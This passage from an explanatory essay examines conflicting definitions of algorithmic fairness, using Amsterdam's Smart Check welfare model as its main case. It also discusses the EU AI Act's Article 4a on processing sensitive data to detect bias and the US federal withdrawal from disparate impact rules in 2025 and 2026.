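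The rule works better for hiring than for benefits. An agency that approves 95 percent of citizens' claims and 90 percent of migrants' claims has a ratio of about 0.95, yet it refuses migrants twice as often. The rule also doesn't measure whether the refusals were correct.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable scores

Anyone who compares mistakes instead of selections has to decide which mistakes to compare. Suppose software screens 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups, A and B. Group A has 100 incorrect claims and group B has 300, perhaps because group B's members have foreign income and face more complicated forms. The groups' base rates, meaning their shares of incorrect claims, are 10 and 30 percent. The software finds 60 percent of the incorrect claims in each group. The table compares a version whose flags are equally reliable for both groups with a version that wrongly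 flags the same share of correct claims in both.

| | Equally reliable flags: A | Equally reliable flags: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 60 | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| Correct claims flagged | 40 | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 40% | 72% |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 4.4% | 17.1% | 10% | 10% |

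If flags are equally reliable for both groups, people in group B who filled in the form correctly are almost four times as likely to be investigated as those in group A. If error rates are equal instead, a flag is usually wrong for claims from group A and usually right for claims from group B.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless the software makes no wrong flags at all. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of incorrect claims that the software finds, and *r* the share of its flags that are right. The share of correct claims it wrongly flags is then

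*h* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *h* and *r* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the results must differ. An agency could equalise the results only by accepting more of group B's incorrect claims, which would create another unequal error rate.

Alexandra Chouldechova and a team including Jon Kleinberg published separate proofs of conflicts between measures of fairness in 2016, after an argument about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's finding was correct.

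Someone must choose between equal error rates, which an honest claimant in group B has good reason to want, and flags that mean the same thing whoever the claimant is, which a caseworker may want. A data scientist can calculate the burdens each choice would impose but has no special authority to decide who should bear them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials made this choice themselves when they built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that they began designing in 2019. Caseworkers were already passing suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To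 Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would review each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide, all with training on automation bias.

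Officials also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After three meetings, it concluded in March 2022 that the experiment should stop. It objected to using age as a risk factor and considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was supposed to begin.

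The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. It tested the first version on about a year of real applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
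|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch citizens on the last. By the city's own measure, it was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

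The figures also imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones needed investigating. But the city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that suspicion explains part of the difference between the two rates.

To correct the bias, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. The model still did not use nationality to score new applicants, but someone who wants individuals treated alike could object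 that the engineers had used it to decide whom the model would flag for investigation.

In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the city found the model 20 percent more accurate than its caseworkers. But the first version had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, widened.

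### The pilot and its end

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model between spring and August 2023. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed results the city calculated for it, found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners.

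The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, is more favorable. It says that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. On bias, at least, both accounts may be fair. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The rate for women would be about 22 percent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the model had made more mistakes in total, the same percentage difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

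In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another year to improve it. The council confirmed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

People who want systems judged by their results can point out that testing revealed the problem after a few months, whereas DUO's rule ran for more than a decade. But the decision also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

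Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought better engineering would not have helped. A model that is fair to migrants on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and unfairness is harder to detect in smaller groups. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Mistakes would do less harm, since a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

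### Measuring bias without sensitive data

Amsterdam could compare nationalities because it had recorded them. Most organisations do not know their applicants' ethnic origin, religion or disabilities, and the GDPR restricts the collection of such data. Even Britain's DWP, which must look for disparities between groups under the Bridges ruling, could measure them only by age in its advances model. An organisation without this data cannot tell whether it treats minorities equally.

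Holstege and colleagues tested a partial solution on DUO's rule. Their software groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for a cluster that the rule flags unusually often. It needs no data on ethnicity. The cluster with the most bias contained many vocational students and students living near their parents, and it matched the group that an earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged.

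This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule itself gave points for vocational education and living near one's parents. The researchers knew the disparity was also ethnic only because the national statistics office had supplied totals by country of birth and origin. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

The statistics office may be the better model. Ilse Marin's agency could send such an office its lists of flagged and unflagged claimants and receive only totals by ethnic origin, so no caseworker would learn anyone's background. This would not help an employer in a country whose government keeps no records of ethnic origin, or a group so small that a total could identify its members.

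### Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that a deployer's actions can cause bias too. An organisation that relies on the article must meet six conditions:

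- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
- the organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
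- its records explain why it needed the data.

The article permits deployers to look for bias but expressly does not oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so from December 2027, when their other duties start. Marin's managers may therefore collect data on ethnic origin to test the scores for bias, but they may also skip the test and remain unaware of any bias.

Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. The ban on sharing makes it hard for thirty cities with the same software to pool their data on a small minority, or for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis. The requirement to delete the data after correcting a bias means that an agency would have to collect it again to notice if bias returned, as it did in Amsterdam.

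EDRi and its partner organisations object to the article itself. They argue that it will make sensitive data a normal part of building AI, including systems exempt from most of the Act's other requirements because they are not high-risk. They also doubt that pseudonymisation offers enough protection, since recent AI tools can often identify the people behind the codes. Their concern has a precedent in the Dutch tax administration's misuse of its data on parents' nationality. A promise to use such data only against discrimination gives little assurance unless outsiders can check it, which is another reason to leave the data with a statistics office where possible.

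### The federal retreat in the United States

While the EU was making unequal results easier to measure, the US government was giving up their use as evidence. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". It directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law permits, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Agencies began to rewrite their rules later that year, and several changes followed in 2026:

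- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules with effect from 21 July. The test dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.
- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)).
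- The Education Department followed in July. It now treats a school policy that harms one racial group more than others as discriminatory only if the harm is intentional, Ma (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

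In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to presume that requirements such as aptitude tests are related to the job. Employers would only need to show that a practice is rational or helpful, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice, and no outside factor, caused the disparity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

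The effects vary by law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so applicants can still sue on that basis over race or sex, regardless of the agencies' position. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce the federal disparate impact rules on race that apply to schools and public transport. Only the agencies could, and they have now withdrawn those rules. The law on credit is disputed, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits from states or consumer groups.

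A standard based on intention works poorly for software, which can disadvantage a group without anyone meaning it to. Nobody at DUO, for example, seems to have meant to single out migrants. The standard may also discourage companies from testing whether their software harms anyone, because finding a disparity creates evidence that they knew about it, while a company that never tests faces little legal risk.

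On 8 December 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by type of job, as they had since 1966 (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026)). In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) had urged readers to defend the reports. They helped investigators decide which employers to examine, though they could not have shown how a hiring tool treated older applicants like Derek Mobley, because they cover employees and not rejected applicants.

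Several states have gone the other way. New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rules in 2025. That year Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender, partly because its AI models could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and even Colorado's scaled-back act leaves existing discrimination law in place. Steptoe advises lenders that the risk now comes from states and private lawsuits rather than federal supervisors. Applicants' protection now depends more on where they live.

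### Who should choose and who should check

Legislators have the best claim to set the standard, because it determines who is harmed by mistakes. They could specify which groups an organisation must compare, which errors matter most for each kind of decision, and how large a gap between groups it must justify. In Amsterdam, officials picked the measure of fairness, and councillors had little say until the end. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker said that what counts as bias is a question for politics or ethics, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Courts would still have to protect small groups that a majority might ignore.

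Providers and deployers have to do most of the measuring. A provider can compare results across all its customers, and a deployer knows which decisions it later had to reverse. Regulators and equality bodies can repeat some of the calculations, which matters because an organisation that chooses its own measure can usually find one that makes it look fair. Organisations that represent claimants can explain which mistakes hurt most, but they need to be involved before the design is settled. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which the prospect of a right to appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

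Better evidence could narrow the dispute. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system, notes that few independent studies examine systems in use. The most useful new evidence would come from having examiners fully investigate a random sample of applications, flagged or not, without knowing the applicants' backgrounds. This would show how much base rates differ between groups and how much the recorded differences reflect earlier suspicion.

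Providers could also publish how much accuracy they lose when they reduce a disparity. If a hiring tool works just as well without counting punctuality, both sides should want to drop that criterion. If it works much worse, legislators at least know how much accuracy would be lost for a more equal result.

Researchers could also test whether disparate impact law pushes employers into quotas. They could compare hiring in states that keep the law with hiring in states that rely on the federal government, and see whether less qualified people get jobs where employers fear such lawsuits. The reports that the EEOC has just abolished would have been an obvious first source of data.
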